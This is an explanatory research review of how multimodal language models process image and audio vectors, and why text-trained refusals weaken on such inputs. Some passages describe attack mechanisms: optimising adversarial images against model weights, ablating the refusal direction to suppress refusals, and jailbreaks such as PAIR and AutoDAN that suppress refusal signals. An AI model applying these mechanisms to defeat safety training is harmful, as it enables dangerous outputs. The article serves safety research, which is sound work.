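# Continuous inputs to language models and the safety training they may bypass

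## How text, images and other vectors enter a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many of the large models now in use are multimodal, meaning that they also accept images and, in some cases, sound and video. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and most of the examples in that training are text. An image or a sound clip reaches the model as a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that do not come from the model's vocabulary. Models often refuse less when harmful content arrives this way. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in tests Qwen-VL-Chat, an early model from Alibaba, withstood 71% of pornographic inputs written as text and 4% of images with the same meaning. Researchers disagree about what happens between the input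 and the answer to cause this.

### From a typed request to an answer

Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" A program outside the network, the tokenizer, cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. In Gemma 4, a family of models with public weights, that list has 262,000 entries (Google DeepMind's Gemma team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). Control tokens mark where the user's turn ends. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up one row of a table. That row is the token embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs.

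The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stage as a running sum. At each position the sum starts with the token embedding. Every layer has an attention module followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and each module reads the current vector and adds its output back:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

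Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the model's vector for one position after layer ℓ, while a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP. The running sum is called the residual stream. It carries information between modules but does no computing itself, and a module's output stays in the stream unless a later module cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. It uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each permitted position j, and normalises the results into weights A(i,j) that sum to one over j. Another matrix maps the weighted sum of the values, Σ A(i,j) v(j), back into the residual stream at position i. In the models discussed here, a text position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

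After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other answer, when the most probable next tokens form an opening such as "I am sorry".

### From an image to visual tokens

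An image has no tokens to look up, so most multimodal models begin with an encoder, a separate network that cuts the picture into patches and computes a feature vector for each. A second module, the adapter, converts these features into vectors of the width that the language model takes in. The adapter can be very small. In Qwen3-VL, a more recent Alibaba family, it is a two-layer MLP that merges each 2×2 block of features into one vector (Qwen team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Each vector that an adapter produces is called a visual token, although it has no entry in any vocabulary. Gemma 4 limits the number of visual tokens per image, with a maximum that ranges from 70 to 1,120 depending on the setting.

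Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write out the joined sequence. With f₁ to fₘ for the encoder's features and e₁ to eₙ for the token embeddings of the typed text, it is

x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where pᵢ = proj(fᵢ)

and proj is the adapter. The order varies between models, and it matters, because typed words that come before the image cannot attend to it.

To train the adapter, developers show the model images with captions and minimise −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, image), summed over the caption's tokens. In the simplest recipe, only the adapter's weights change. Krojer and colleagues trained nine pairings of encoder and language model this way, and a judge model gave the resulting captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for a fully trained product. So a language model can interpret images fairly well even when its own weights have never been adjusted for them. The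 loss depends only on the caption's probability, so training doesn't push visual tokens to resemble token embeddings, and the visual tokens it produces resemble the middle-layer states of text more than its embeddings.

Production models are trained more extensively. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the adapter alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. The first stage fits the images to the language model, and the second also adapts the language model to the images.

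Sound enters in a similar way. The two smallest Gemma 4 models encode it in 40-millisecond chunks and pass on the encoder's continuous output, without rounding it to a fixed set of codes. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no image or sound encoder. It projects raw patches of 48×48 pixels and raw chunks of 640 sound samples straight into the language model. All of these are injected vectors, meaning they enter the model without a lookup in its vocabulary.

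### Three points of entry

Most adapter models place injected vectors at the input layer, in the same sequence as the token embeddings. The vectors then pass through every layer, as text does. If they bypass some early safety computation, it can only be because the early layers hardly change them or fail to extract from them what they would extract from text.

How much the early layers do with injected vectors depends on the model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two models without encoders, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small. They ran the same speech clips next to different texts and pictures and compared the hidden states at the audio positions. In Gemma, these states barely depended on the accompanying text and pictures up to layer 12 of 48. They matched acoustic features best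 at layer 3, speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9, and from layer 10 they increasingly matched the meaning of whole sentences. The early layers were processing the audio as an encoder would, so early layers do not always ignore injected vectors. This is weaker evidence about models whose encoder delivers finished features.

Harwath and colleagues also processed text, image and sound separately and merged them only at a chosen layer. Accuracy on questions that need both picture and sound stayed near its normal 40% for merges up to layer 12, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing as the merge came later. If a harmful meaning arises only from combining a picture with a question, this model probably has little chance of recognising it before layer 12.

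Vectors can also enter a language model at a middle layer, which is called late insertion. To save computation, Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepInsert*, built models in which only the text passes through the early layers. The image, audio or molecular vectors bypass those layers and join the text further up. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model, image positions and text exchange information mostly in the intermediate layers, and having the image vectors skip the first few layers barely reduced accuracy. Late insertion is related to stitching, in which researchers join the first part of one network to the later part of another, usually through a small trained map.

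Some models combine the two. Qwen3-VL puts visual tokens at the input and adds further visual vectors to the hidden states of the first three layers, a design adapted from an earlier model, DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry affects the answer more. They recoloured one object in a photograph, sent the recoloured version to one entry and the original to the other, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, sending the recoloured version to the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and sending it to the later entries changed none. In DeepStack, the figures were 5% for the input and 63% for the later entries. It is therefore hard to tell from the architecture alone which entry harmful content would act through.

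The third option is to supply keys and values directly. Attention gets information from other positions only through their keys and values, so a designer can supply an image without giving it a position in the residual stream. *Flamingo* (2022) added new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of a language model, with queries computed from the text and keys and values from the image. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 has such a layer after every fourth ordinary layer. Its original layers never operate on image vectors. The first four operate on text states with no image information, and the later ones operate on text states to which cross-attention has added some.

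A model can also attend to keys and values that its own layers did not compute, if they are placed in its KV cache. As *Cartridges* (2025) explains, this cache normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), the cache instead holds trained parameters that serve as a compressed substitute for long documents, and the model's weights stay fixed. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) copies one model's cache into another at the same layers, which works for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B because both have 36 layers and caches of identical shape.

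### Refusal training

After pretraining alone, a language model will continue almost any text. It learns to refuse in later training, which is well documented for Llama 3. Meta collected adversarial prompts, which try to elicit a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which sound alarming but deserve help. It first trained the model to imitate good responses to both kinds, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Meta guided the mix by measuring how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless request. Other training methods add written reasoning about whether to comply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the choice of method changes the internal computation behind a refusal.

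The examples are mostly text because unsafe images and videos are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Multimodal models therefore tend to get their refusals from the language model inside them. In Llama 3, for example, Meta pretrained the image adapter, then swapped in the weights of the finished text model and kept them frozen while it tuned the image encoder and adapter on conversations about images. Anything those frozen weights contributed to refusal came from training on text.

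### Four explanations of weak refusal

Four explanations could account for weak refusal on injected vectors. More than one may hold in the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

According to the *skipped processing* view, the layers that recognise harm never process the injected vectors, or hardly change them. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) comes closest to this view. It locates the layers responsible for safety early in the network and the layers where the meaning of the whole input forms in the middle, so a model may evaluate safety before it has understood the input. If skipped processing is right, models should refuse harmful injected inputs less often the deeper the vectors are inserted. They should still refuse a harmful typed sentence beside an innocent picture about as often as before, because typed words pass through every layer even when the picture is inserted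 late.

Under the *mismatched representation* explanation, the layers process the vectors but cannot recognise harm in this form. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer* argues for this explanation, citing evidence that images and equivalent texts produce poorly aligned hidden states at the layers that trigger refusal. If this is right, moving the vectors towards their text counterparts should restore refusal without training on harmful images. In support, *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a significant recovery after shifting the states back during inference, and *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) preserved more of the text model's safety by narrowing the gap during pretraining. This explanation also complicates the test of skipped processing, because a vector made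 for the input may simply have the wrong form for layer 8.

The direction of the mismatch is less clear. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that adding an image pushes hidden states towards the side that the model treats as safe. D'Incà and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Gemma 3, where the hidden states for both harmless and harmful pictures leaned towards the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the hidden states suppresses refusals, and adding it causes them. Subtracting the average state for randomly coloured images separated the harmful pictures from the harmless ones again. Whether images push towards or away from refusal probably depends on the model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached an empty image to text requests and saw a clear shift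 in 17 of 22 model settings, 10 towards more refusal and 7 towards less. A blank image contains no harm for any layer to fail to detect, so the four explanations together don't account for all the effects of images on refusal.

The simplest explanation, *missing training*, is that refusal training contained too few harmful examples in this kind of input, so adding them should help. Such gaps appear even with ordinary inputs. Llama 3's English safety training did not carry over readily to other languages, although every language uses the same vocabulary table and layers. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Gatys and Palaskar (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether they call for a written answer or for a point or box on the image. Models refused 31–59 percentage points less often when asked for a point or box, and fine-tuning two of the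 models raised refusal by 77–95 points on two benchmarks. On the input side, *MSR-Align* (2025) reports better robustness after training on safety reasoning about images. These improvements are weaker evidence for missing training than they appear, because training can also repair a mismatch, and Gatys and Palaskar's fine-tuning moved harmful requests towards the refusal direction. If training on many varied examples failed to help, that would be strong evidence against missing training.

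The last candidate, *room to search*, concerns attackers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) argues that hostile images are orders of magnitude easier to construct than hostile text because pixels are nearly continuous. The number of possible inputs is only part of the reason, since twenty tokens from Gemma's vocabulary already allow about 10¹⁰⁸ combinations. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the probability of a harmful answer, and then adjust all the pixels at once. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly in this way. Qwen-VL-Chat's 4% against 71% is hard to reconcile with room to search being the only explanation, because then only optimised inputs would succeed, and models would refuse an ordinary harmful photograph as reliably as the same content in words.

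## What adapter outputs resemble inside the model

The early layers of a language model are trained on token embeddings, so they can process an adapter's output much as they process a word if it resembles a token embedding. If the output is more like a hidden state from the middle of the network, the early layers receive something they would normally help produce, and the skipped processing explanation becomes more plausible. To distinguish these cases, researchers look for the text vectors that a visual token most resembles.

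### Looking up a vector that has no entry

The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. For a visual token p and a text vector r, it is

cos(p, r) = (p · r) / (‖p‖ ‖r‖)

where p · r is the dot product and ‖p‖ is the length of p. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Length has no effect on it.

The simplest method takes r from the embedding table and picks the vocabulary items with the highest values. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *BASIC* that the nearest item for some patches was a fitting word such as "clock" or "white", but many others matched meaningless fragments. When they replaced every visual token with the embedding of its nearest item, the model could still describe a photograph of a clock tower, so these matches capture much of what the model uses. But the table has only one vector per item, so "stories"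 has the same embedding whether it means tales or the floors of a building.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the output vocabulary instead. It takes the matrix that normally scores the vocabulary after the last layer and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the visual tokens inside the outline of a plate in a photograph yield nothing informative in the early layers, and "plate", "white" and "round" appear only from the middle layers onwards. The early states may still hold this information, because the output matrix suits states that are nearly ready for predicting the next token and may fail on a state that holds the same information in another form. The logit lens also tends to return continuations. On a patch that showed the printed word "couch", Krojer and colleagues got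 "es" and "potato".

LatentLens takes r from the hidden states of real sentences. It runs a large collection of captions through the language model and saves the hidden states of their words at several layers. The nearest saved state comes with a word, the caption containing it and a layer number. For instance, an image patch showing part of a building matched the state of "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories.

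Here is an invented example in two dimensions. A patch shows a padlock, and the adapter turns it into p = (6, 8). The candidates are the token embedding of "lock", (1, 0), and the hidden states of the same word in the caption "a rusty lock on a gate": (2, 1) after layer 2, (4, 4) after layer 8 and (0, 5) after layer 16. Their cosines with p are 0.60, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.80. The best match is the layer-8 state, although p has only just arrived at the input and no layer has changed it yet. Making p a hundred times longer would alter none of these figures. (Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and their similarities are much lower.)

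### How often the matches make sense

For the main test, Krojer and colleagues used their nine pairings, each of which joins a frozen language model (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2-7B) to an image encoder (CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2) through a three-layer MLP. They also examined six released models, from LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters to Molmo with 72 billion. Their sentences were 2.99 million captions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset. They kept at most 20 states per vocabulary item and layer, from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and two layers at the end of the network.

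The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether a match fitted the image. They gave it the picture, with the region around the patch outlined in red, and the five nearest words. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the region, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4% of these. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

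Averaged over all 15 models and all layers tested, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, against 32% with the embedding table and 24% with the logit lens. The criterion is generous, since only one of five words has to fit. An adapter that had completed only 100 of its 12,000 training steps scored about 12%, which roughly indicates how many tokens pass by chance. The methods still differ widely. In the Qwen2 pairs, the embedding table gave a fitting word for fewer than 20% of tokens, while LatentLens stayed between 60% and 85% in almost all nine pairs and at nearly every layer. Visual tokens from DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text, matched fitting words about as often as those from the other vision encoders.

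The adapter's training task affected interpretability much more than its design did. In the OLMo–CLIP pair, replacing the MLP with a single linear map changed the result by 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers trained an adapter only to tell whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, interpretability fell by 34 points, and the tokens that still counted as interpretable mostly matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Resemblance to meaningful text seems to come from training on captions, so an injected vector from another source, such as an attacker's optimiser, may not have it.

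Results for the released models varied more. Molmo-7B reached 86%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 33–35%. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced the low values in these two models, and a similar dip in Qwen2-VL-7B, to hub neighbours, a few stored states that were nearest to most visual tokens regardless of the image. Standardising each dimension by its mean and spread removed the hubs, and interpretability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. The 68% average includes the uncorrected figures, so it is probably a little low.

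### Which layer the matches come from

Most of the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8 with OLMo and SigLIP, and from layer 16 with Qwen2 and SigLIP. For the Qwen2 pair, this held for visual tokens at every depth. Krojer and colleagues call this jump from the input to the middle layers the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six released models.

They also measured how much each vector's direction changes across layers by taking the cosine similarity between its state at each layer and its starting state. This similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text, but often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers for visual tokens. They interpret this to mean that the encoder and adapter have already put each patch in context, so the frozen language model has little left to change.

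Qwen2-VL-7B is a partial exception. Its developers also trained the language model on images, and its visual tokens at the input matched text from layer 4. From layer 1 onwards, they matched text from their own layer, and their similarity to their starting point dropped from 0.96 to 0.10 across the network. Most developers of finished products also adjust the language model, so the results from the nine frozen pairs probably understate how much a deployed model changes visual tokens.

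### From resemblance to skipped processing

A visual token that looks like a layer-8 state still enters at the input and passes through every layer, so the resemblance doesn't show that it has skipped the first eight layers or any recognition of harm that happens there. It suggests only that the early layers have less processing to do. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) propose that this is because early layers assemble fragments of words into words and phrases, which images don't need. In their tests, models could do without most early processing of images but not of text. But they tested this on ordinary benchmarks, which would not reveal the loss of a computation that matters only for harmful requests.

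The matches are also weak. In two of the pairs, cosine similarities between visual tokens at layer 16 and their nearest stored states clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. At a cosine of 0.4, only 16% (0.4²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other's direction. A visual token for a weapon could have the layer-8 state of "gun" as its nearest stored state and still lack whatever component the model uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

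The layer numbers are approximate too. The collection held no states between layers 8 and 16, so a token matched to layer 8 might really be closest to layer 6 or 11. It also held no token embeddings, although these probably wouldn't have been the nearest matches anyway: in the OLMo–CLIP pair, the similarity to the nearest embedding was only about 0.07–0.15. Hub neighbours are a more serious problem. If one stored state is nearest to most visual tokens, the tokens will all seem to resemble its layer. A hub could explain the constant match to layer 16 in the Qwen2–SigLIP pair, although Krojer and colleagues report hubs only for three released models. They also checked for another known distortion, a few oversized dimensions dominating the cosine similarity, and found no systematic sign of it.

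Because cosine ignores length, it also hides a rival explanation for why visual tokens change so little. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, a study from 2024, had already described very long vectors inside frozen language models, with the longest at image and other perceptual positions. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average lengths in several released models:

| Model | Visual token | Token embedding | Ratio |
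|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Ovis 2.5 | 64.0 | 1.38 | 46 |

In these models, each module first rescales the vector it reads to a standard size, so the size of its output doesn't depend on how long the vector was. The output then goes into the running sum, where the vector still has its full length. If the output has length C and forms an angle φ with the hidden state h, the state turns by an angle θ:

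tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

Adding a module output of length 1 at right angles to the state turns a text vector of length 1 by 45° but a visual token of length 40 by only 1.4°, even though the module may have done the same amount of processing on both.

This would matter for refusal if an early module recognised harm and wrote a signal of fixed size into the residual stream. The signal would hardly change a visual token with a large norm, so it would be a much smaller part of what later modules read. Li and colleagues tested only ordinary tasks, so it remains open whether this happens.

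Their measurements mostly fit the formula. In the models that project continuous features, visual tokens changed direction more slowly than text, and the difference was greatest in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where the ratios are high. Ovis 2.5 doesn't fit, because its visual tokens are 46 times as long as its token embeddings, yet both kinds of vector changed at about the same rate. Ovis builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, so length can't be the whole cause.

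Visual tokens don't need to change slowly for a model to perform well, either. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models with an extra normalisation step that gave visual tokens the same length as text embeddings. Visual and text vectors then changed at more similar rates, and the average benchmark score of the version built on Llama 3.2 rose from 59.0 to 62.0. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that shrinking the visual tokens of an already trained model to a hundredth of their length also restored the early changes, but harmed image understanding. A model apparently comes to depend on the token lengths it was trained with.

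Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the matches affect what a model does, which they name as a crucial limitation. Their results suggest that the matches are only loosely connected to the model's behaviour. The DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions than the others, scoring 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8, although their visual tokens were interpretable about as often. Early in training, after 1,000 steps, 67% of the visual tokens in the OLMo–CLIP pair were interpretable in layers 0 and 1, but only 17% in the later layers. A vector can therefore resemble a meaningful text state when it enters the model without the rest of the network processing it as one. Matches for single patches also reveal little about whether a request is harmful. Most of the matching words name something visible in the picture, such as an object or a colour, and whether a picture of a knife is part of a harmful request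 depends on what the user asks.

### Where images and text align

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that vision and language align only deep inside the network. They used a linear adapter to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, then examined the visual tokens with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the state from them. Each layer had its own autoencoder, trained on text at that layer. If a visual token's hidden state resembles those of text, the autoencoder should rebuild it accurately from few features, and the descriptions of those features should fit the image. All three measures converged only around layer 18 of 26.

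The Mid-Layer Leap would explain part of this. LatentLens can match a visual token at layer 2 with text from any stored layer, whereas an autoencoder for layer 2 fits only text from layer 2, so it should do badly on a vector that resembles a layer-8 state. Vector length may also contribute, because Venhoff and colleagues measured the squared error of the rebuilt state. At the same relative accuracy, a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared error. Some disagreement about depth remains. Layer 18 is about 70% of the way through Gemma 2, while layer 8 is only a quarter of the way through OLMo. The methods ran on different models, so this disagreement could come from either the models or the measures.

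Palacios and colleagues measured alignment at a different position. They studied seven models, including LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and the cross-attention model Llama 3.2 Vision. They gave each model a question with a picture, then the same question with a caption in place of the picture, and compared the hidden states of the last token in the prompt. For each picture prompt they found its nearest neighbour among the other picture prompts, then checked how that neighbour ranked by closeness among the caption prompts. For N prompts, the score is

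Δ = (2/N²) Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is that rank. The score is about 1 if the two sets are unrelated and close to 0 if they have the same neighbours. Alignment was strongest in layers 6–13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8–13 of InternVL2-8B and 16–22 of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Training the models to follow instructions about images had increased it substantially.

The last token of the prompt is a text token, and it contains no information about the picture until attention brings it there. Weak alignment at this position in early layers is therefore little evidence about the form of the visual tokens, which may resemble text from the start. Palacios and colleagues themselves describe their results as consistent with the Mid-Layer Leap. For refusals, though, the last position may matter more, because the model generates the first word of its answer from there.

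Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute the view that text and image representations align only in late layers. They took the hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and optimised an image until its state at the same layer pointed in a similar direction. Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If GPT-5 can recognise Jupiter, the word and the image must share some information about it at that layer. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities. It was given the category as a hint, and without it GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. A failure is weak evidence that the representations don't align, because the optimiser may have missed a suitable image.

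Tests with ordinary photographs support the same conclusion. In the early layers, the internal state for the word "apple" was more similar to the states for photographs of apples than to those for photographs of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". In roughly layers 15–22 of Gemma 3, the states for both words were more similar to those for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit, but this did not occur in InternVL 3.

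Wybitul and colleagues compare states at the same layer, so alignment at layer 1 seems to contradict the Mid-Layer Leap. The conflict may arise because, before computing the cosine, they subtract the average state of 100 other words from each word and the average patch of a plain grey image from each patch. This removes what all words, or all patches, share and leaves what distinguishes one concept from another. The original LatentLens comparison kept the shared part. A picture of a lock may therefore differ from other pictures in the same direction as the word "lock" differs from other words, even though visual tokens as a group lie closer to middle-layer text.

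The layers also appear to bring visual tokens gradually closer to text. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that visual tokens which enter at the input converge on the region that text occupies as they pass through the network, while image vectors fed separately into the layers stay apart from text at every depth. Tang and colleagues also found that many visual tokens start with meaningless matches in the embedding table and acquire fitting ones in the early layers. A vector can move closer to the table without gaining information, but both results make it harder to argue that the language model leaves visual tokens unchanged.

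Most of the dispute therefore comes from measuring different things, but the distinction between shared and distinguishing components matters for safety. If early layers already represent individual concepts in similar directions for pictures and words, failures to recognise harm in images probably don't happen because the layers can't process them. An offset common to all images could still cause problems by moving every picture towards or away from the point at which a model refuses. This kind of mismatch fits the result of D'Incà and colleagues on Gemma 3, because their remedy, subtracting an average image state, is much the same operation that Wybitul and colleagues used to find alignment at layer 1.

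## Where a model computes its refusals

Skipped processing can weaken refusal only if refusal depends on something that early layers compute and injected vectors lack. Researchers have looked for this computation mainly with text inputs. They separate harmfulness recognition, which adds information to the hidden states that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, from refusal writing, which later makes a refusal the likely output.

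When a user types "How do I build a pipe bomb?", the chat software adds control tokens that open the model's turn, and the model predicts the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. If the user instead sends a photograph of the bomb and asks "How do I build this?", the prompt still ends with the same control token. Most of the experiments below measure what happens at this position.

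### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one vector per model was enough to switch refusals on and off. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and recorded the hidden states at the positions after the instruction. For each of these positions and each layer, they took the difference between the two averages:

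r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They then tested these candidates on other prompts and kept the most effective one. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, and the projection r̂ · h measures how far a hidden state h extends along the direction. To remove the direction, they subtracted that part of the state at every layer and position:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

To add it, they used h′ = h + r at a single layer.

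For example, if the average state is (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing the r̂ component from the state (3, 2) gives (0, 2), and adding r to it gives (7, 2). The second number, which stands for all other information about the request, doesn't change. In all 13 chat models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters, removing the component suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding r made the models refuse harmless ones.

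Later studies found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of infinitely many directions that can all control refusal. The direction can also depend on how the request is written. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) removed the direction for ordinary Arabic while models read requests in rewritten scripts. This removed the refusals when a model read the new script poorly, but some refusals depended on something else when it read the script well. A refusal direction measured on text may therefore miss part of what makes a model refuse an image.

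The direction r also doesn't identify which layer computes the refusal. Removing it acts on all layers at once. Arditi and colleagues took r from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, but they had excluded the last fifth of the layers when choosing it.

### Recognising harm

A model's hidden states distinguish harmful text from harmless text within the first few layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained probes (small classifiers) on the hidden states at the last position. Before the first layer, the probes did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. The probes did about as well on models without safety training, so pretraining alone seems to teach this distinction.

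The probes fail before the first layer because the chat format ends every request with the same token. That token's embedding contains no information about the request, so the last position can get this information only through attention.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the contribution of each module in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair has a base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model its developers made from it. For every layer, the researchers trained one probe on the attention module's output a(ℓ) and another on the MLP's output m(ℓ). They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

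An output can carry information that the residual stream already holds. To find out what each module adds, they also compared the stream before and after its output. For attention this gain is

δ(ℓ) = AUC[h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ)] − AUC[h(ℓ−1)]

Attention outputs had a higher average AUC than MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the widest gap in the early layers. Early attention also added most of the separability, while the MLPs added almost none. This is partly because the measurements were taken at the last token, where an MLP can only work on what attention has brought there. MLPs at an earlier word such as "bomb" may do much of the recognising before any attention head copies the result to the last token.

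The gains in later layers may be small because a head gets a gain near zero when it delivers information that an earlier head has already delivered. Measuring δ on text therefore doesn't show whether later heads could replace an early head that failed to detect the harm.

What the probes detect is less clear. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained similar probes on three models, then tested them on harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The probes classified these much as they classified harmful requests. They may partly be detecting alarming words or topics. The question "How do I build this?", asked about a photograph, contains no alarming words, so a model that relies on such cues could miss the harm in the image even if its early layers process it fully.

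A model can recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make it interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal training, suppress these directions before the answer starts. In the three models that Weng and colleagues plotted, the effect differed between attacks. Prompts from ReNeLLM, which wraps a request in another task, produced weak signals of both recognition and refusal writing. Prompts from two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, left more of the recognition intact but still led to little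 refusal writing.

How well a model recognises the harm in a picture could distinguish between explanations for why it fails to refuse. If the picture skips some of the model's processing, or its representation is mismatched, the model should recognise the harm only weakly. If the problem is missing training, the model could recognise the harm and still fail to write the refusal.

### Writing the refusal

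To measure refusal writing, Weng and colleagues chose a set R of tokens that typically begin refusals and a set C that typically begin compliant answers. They applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state h, as in the logit lens, to get a score z for each token, and computed

RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

with the first sum over R and the second over C. This refusal evidence score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the refusal tokens are as a group. If they are equally probable before an MLP acts and four times as probable afterwards, the MLP has written log 4, or about 1.4. The researchers averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, since a module that promotes refusal for every prompt isn't responding to harm.

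The MLPs wrote more than attention by this measure in all 18 instruct models. The MLP total was higher in the instruct model than in the base model in every pair, while the attention total was higher in only 12. Average probe AUC did not increase systematically. Refusal training seems mainly to teach models to act on a distinction they can already make.

The writing also moved towards the end of the network. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23.01% of the positive MLP writing in the base models, close to the 25% an even spread would give, and 63.86% in the instruct models.

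Training may not explain all of that shift, because only the instruct models received a chat format. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six pairs, giving both models in each pair identical plain text. MLP writing was again stronger after training in all six, but the final quarter's share rose in only two, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. In Gemma 4 12B it fell from 20% to 15%. Deployed chat models use a chat format, so the late concentration probably occurs in them too, though the format may cause part of it.

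The logit lens could also exaggerate the concentration. A module in layer 10 could determine the refusal but represent it in a form that the output matrix doesn't map to refusal tokens. The logit lens would then attribute the refusal to the later MLPs that convert this representation into "I am sorry". Weng and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on three models with other lists of tokens, and the final layer made the largest single contribution in 11 of 12 cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on one list, but every version used the same output matrix, so the repeats don't rule out this error.

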